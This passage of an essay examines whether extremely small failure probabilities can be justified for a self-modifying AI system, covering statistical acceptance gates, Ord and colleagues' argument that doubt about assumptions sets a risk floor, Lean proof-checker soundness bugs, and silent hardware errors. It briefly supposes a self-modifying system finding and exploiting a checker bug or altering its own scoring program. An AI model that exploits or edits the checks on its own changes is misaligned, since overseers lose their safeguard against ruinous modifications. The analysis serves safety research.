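Whether improvement must stop depends on the *VC dimension* of the models the system can reach, which is the largest number of data points that those models can label in every possible way. In one of the paper's examples, a system classifies numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Polynomials of degree d can give any labels to d + 1 different numbers. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it can eventually fit 1,000 random labels perfectly without learning anything about the next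 label.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the VC dimension of all the reachable models together stays below a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a series of simple families can combine into one with unlimited VC dimension. They propose a gate that accepts a new version only if it does better on validation data by a set margin and belongs to a family whose size the developer limited in advance. The gate can reuse the same validation data for any number of modifications, because the guarantee covers every model in the family.

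The amount of data required is roughly proportional to K + ln(1/δ), where K is the limit on the VC dimension and δ is the error level. If K is 1,000, reducing δ from 5% to 10^-100 raises this sum from 1,003 to 1,230, which requires only about 23% more data.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, so a system without such a limit need not fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very large networks often learn well without these guarantees. A finite limit can also be too large to be useful. A program stored in 16 gigabytes is one of at most 2^(1.28 × 10^11) programs, so the VC dimension is finite, but a guarantee for all of them to within one percentage point would require more than 10^14 examples.

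Wang and colleagues' gate also limits improvement regardless of its error level. If every accepted modification must reduce the average error by at least τ, the number of acceptances can't exceed the total possible reduction divided by τ. A system that starts with an error rate of 30% and can reach 5% at best can make at most 25 improvements of one percentage point each. A billion successive improvements on a score between 0 and 1 would have to average less than 10^-9 each. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take more than 10^19 test cases by the Hoeffding-based formula for statistical gates, even at an ordinary error level.

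## Does doubt about the assumptions set a floor under any such number?

Anyone who calculates a tiny probability has to make assumptions, such as that the test cases are independent or that the axioms are true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that if the calculated risk is small enough, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

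Let F be a failure, and let A be the statement that the argument for safety is sound, so its assumptions are true and its calculations are correct. Then

P(F) = P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A).

A safety calculation gives only P(F given A), the probability of failure if the argument behind the calculation is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, this is one in a billion. Because the argument looks solid, they give it only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and they put the chance of catastrophe in that case at one in a thousand too. Multiplying these two chances adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times higher than the calculated one. Even if the calculation had given 10^-100, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

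Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate, but when the estimate is 10^-100, almost any other value is higher.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

Journals retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues put the retraction rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Ord and colleagues thought risk analysts were probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

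Drug charts are a poor guide to the reliability of a safety proof, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. But even an argument a million times less likely to be wrong than they estimate would still have a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

They divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 to a calculation mistake, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Another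 calculation mistake, in a search routine in Java's standard library, went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. With those lists, the routine produced a number too large to store, as the n + 1 routine did.

Physicists had also put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would cause a catastrophe by creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the bound it was meant to support.

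The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but in a universe where planets were often destroyed, any observers would still live on one that had survived. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 10^-12 per year, lower than before. So an experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound. The floor depends on P(F given not A) as well as P(not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what P(F given not A) is.

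### What tests and proofs take for granted

A test result can be trusted only if the cases resemble real use and the scoring program is right. The image classifier's p-value of 2 × 10^-427 also depends on the script having drawn the pictures at random and not mixed up the old model with the new one. Even a one in a million chance of such a mix-up is a much stronger reason to doubt the result than the p-value is.

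For a proof, A includes the axioms, the specification, the checker and the hardware. The checker can be wrong, as two bugs in the kernel of the proof checker Lean showed in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make the kernel accept a proof of anything, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited the second bug. The developers fixed that one within an hour of receiving a report, according to a post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

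The second bug worked even against comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have the bug. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a single proof could exploit this bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda, and Kumar demonstrated this. Two checkers with different flaws can therefore accept the same false proof if someone searches for one that exploits both.

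People who read Kumar's proof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a wager on whether, within a year, an incorrect proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

### Silent errors in hardware

A commenter in the 2013 thread pointed out that a theorem prover on real hardware goes wrong far more often than once in 10^100 runs. Data from large computing centres now give a rough idea of how much more often.

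Some chips occasionally return a wrong result without crashing or giving any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language-model training at ByteDance, or about 5 × 10^-7 per GPU-hour. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the calculation.) At that rate, a job running on 10,000 GPUs has an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the monitor checked only some of the calculations.

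Other companies' figures are similar. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which is about 3 × 10^-7 per GPU-hour. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about one chip in a thousand causes silent errors, and Meta (2025) gives the same proportion. Dimitris Gizopoulos warns in Computer Architecture Today that this counts defective chips, not errors, and that the error rate is very hard to know. But Mitra and colleagues tested processors known to be defective and found a median of one wrong output about every 51 days. If one processor in a thousand behaves like this, the average over all processors is about 8 × 10^-7 errors per hour.

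A theorem prover that runs for an hour on one processor therefore has roughly a one in a million chance of a silent error, about 10^94 times the figure in the debate. Most such errors would have no effect or make the checker reject a valid proof. If only one in a million makes it accept an invalid proof, the chance of a wrongful acceptance is about 10^-12 per check, and about 0.1% over a billion checks.

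Repeating every check on a second chip would reduce that total to about 10^-15 if the two chips' errors are independent. Lei and colleagues found that all their incidents came from particular faulty GPUs, so a different chip is a good second check. However, a second chip of the same design wouldn't catch a design mistake. In 1993, between three and five million Intel Pentium processors had the same arithmetic fault.

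Testing a chip once isn't enough either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and about 40% appeared around a year after the chips went into use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, because many faults appear only with particular calculations and inputs. Better tests help. Meta's own check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip maker's tool, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). But when Zheng and colleagues reran the workload that had exposed each fault, some chips went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a fault that rare would take about 300 million clean runs.

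### A shared mistake counts once

None of this rules out the *conditionally independent* failure probability of 10^-100 that Yudkowsky asked for, because that figure is conditional on the shared assumptions being true. Doubts about those assumptions count separately toward the total failure probability.

Suppose that N modifications all rely on the same A, and that each has probability p of ruining the system if A is true. Assume the worst if A is false, that ruin is certain. Then

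total risk ≤ P(not A) + Np.

P(not A) appears only once because a false axiom was false from the start. If A has a one in a thousand chance of being false and there are a billion modifications, the total risk is:

| Chance of ruin per modification if A is true (p) | Np | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-100 | 10^-91 | 0.1% |
| 10^-20 | 10^-11 | 0.1% |
| 10^-12 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10^-11 | 1% | 1.1% |
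| 10^-9 | 1 | 63% |

Doubt about A therefore sets a floor under the total risk, but not under p. If a developer accepted a failure probability of one in a billion per modification because the assumptions were only 99.9% certain anyway, the system would probably fail eventually. But lowering p from 10^-20 to 10^-100 would make almost no difference. Once p is well below 10^-12, only better reasons to believe A can make the system noticeably safer.

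A bug in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run, is an example of a shared mistake. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes how random testing of a compression library verified in Lean exposed the bug. A 156-byte ZIP file could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so anyone who had assumed that this part of the runtime was correct was wrong, however many theorems they had proved. One repair to the runtime would fix it for everyone.

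But one in a thousand may be far too low for P(not A). In mid-July 2026, Lean's kernel had at least two soundness bugs, so the assumption that it was sound was false. If a self-modifying system found such a bug before its developers did, P(F given not A) would be close to one. To lower the floor to 0.1%, developers would probably need a much simpler checker, or one that is itself verified, like Candle.

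### Which assumptions have to be checked again?

Some doubts do return with each modification. Let q be the chance that a modification needs a new assumption that turns out to be false and ruins the system. The bound becomes

total risk ≤ P(not A) + N(q + p).

If q is one in a thousand, the system has only an even chance of surviving about 700 modifications, even if p is 10^-100. To keep the total risk from these new assumptions below 1% over a billion modifications, q must be at most 10^-11, a hundred million times lower than the error rate that Ord and colleagues suggest for a simple calculation.

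So it matters which assumptions stay the same:

| Assumption | Do all modifications share it? |
|---|---|
| The axioms of logic and arithmetic are true | Yes |
| The proof checker or scoring program is right | Yes, if no modification can change it |
| The specification rules out ruin | Yes, if it stays the same and covers every change |
| The formal model of the processor is right | Until the system moves to another kind of processor |
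| The chips are working | No, because chips develop faults with age |
| The tests resemble real use | Only if no modification affects the situations the system meets |
| Testers can recognise every serious failure | Only if new versions fail in ways they already know |

A proof that every later version meets one fixed specification relies mostly on the shared assumptions in this table. Statistical methods can also share assumptions across versions. For example, Freivalds' check relies on the same theorem for every new multiplication routine. The statistical gates on self-modification also keep the same scoring program and random draws, as long as the system can't modify them.

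But test results apply to real use only if the tests resemble it, and a modification can end that resemblance. Restricting every version to inputs it can't influence would help to keep this assumption common to all versions. That might work for a routine that sorts records supplied by another program, but hardly for an agent that decides what to do next.

Proofs lose their advantage when each modification needs its own specification, since each specification may contain a new mistake. They therefore have an advantage for parts of a system whose requirements stay the same, such as the gate, but not for retraining a network, where nobody has a formal definition of harm.

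### Can 10^-100 be a reasonable degree of belief?

We have to assign some outcomes probabilities below 10^-100. Tossing a coin 340 times has about 2 × 10^102 possible results, and if each had a probability above 10^-100, the total would be more than one. Ord and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with the similar point that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million.

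Even with coins, though, the probability depends on whether there is another way to get the result. If there is a one in a billion chance that a coin has two heads, the probability of 333 heads in a row is about one in a billion, not 10^-100 as it would be for a fair coin. A jumbled sequence that nobody wrote down beforehand has no obvious alternative explanation. The ruin of a self-modifying system is more like 333 heads, because a false axiom, a bug in the checker or a mistake in the specification could each cause it.

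Nobody could build a track record that justified such confidence, either. A person well calibrated at this level would be wrong about one such judgement in 10^100, and nobody could make that many, let alone check them.

Physicists have nevertheless spoken of probabilities almost as extreme. Michelangelo Mangano mentioned figures below 10^-40 in a talk about the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) sets this beside a remark by the physicist Lisa Randall that a prediction of low risk means nothing if its assumptions are much less certain. For example, if the physics had a one in 10 billion chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one in 10 billion chance in that case, the risk would be 10^-20, which is 10^20 times 10^-40.

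Mangano and Steven Giddings gave no probability in their published analysis. They made three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that such black holes are harmless. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought this combination much stronger than any one argument. If each argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. Reaching 10^-100 this way would take 34 independent arguments.

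Ord and colleagues also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, because neither choice could plausibly cause a disaster. Changing the code that interprets a system's goals could plausibly cause one, so the risks of making the change and not making it don't cancel out.

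They admit that their own argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people should take calculated probabilities at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure in their example is one in a million. The overall estimate is then about one in 10 million, whether the original calculation gave one in a billion or 10^-100.
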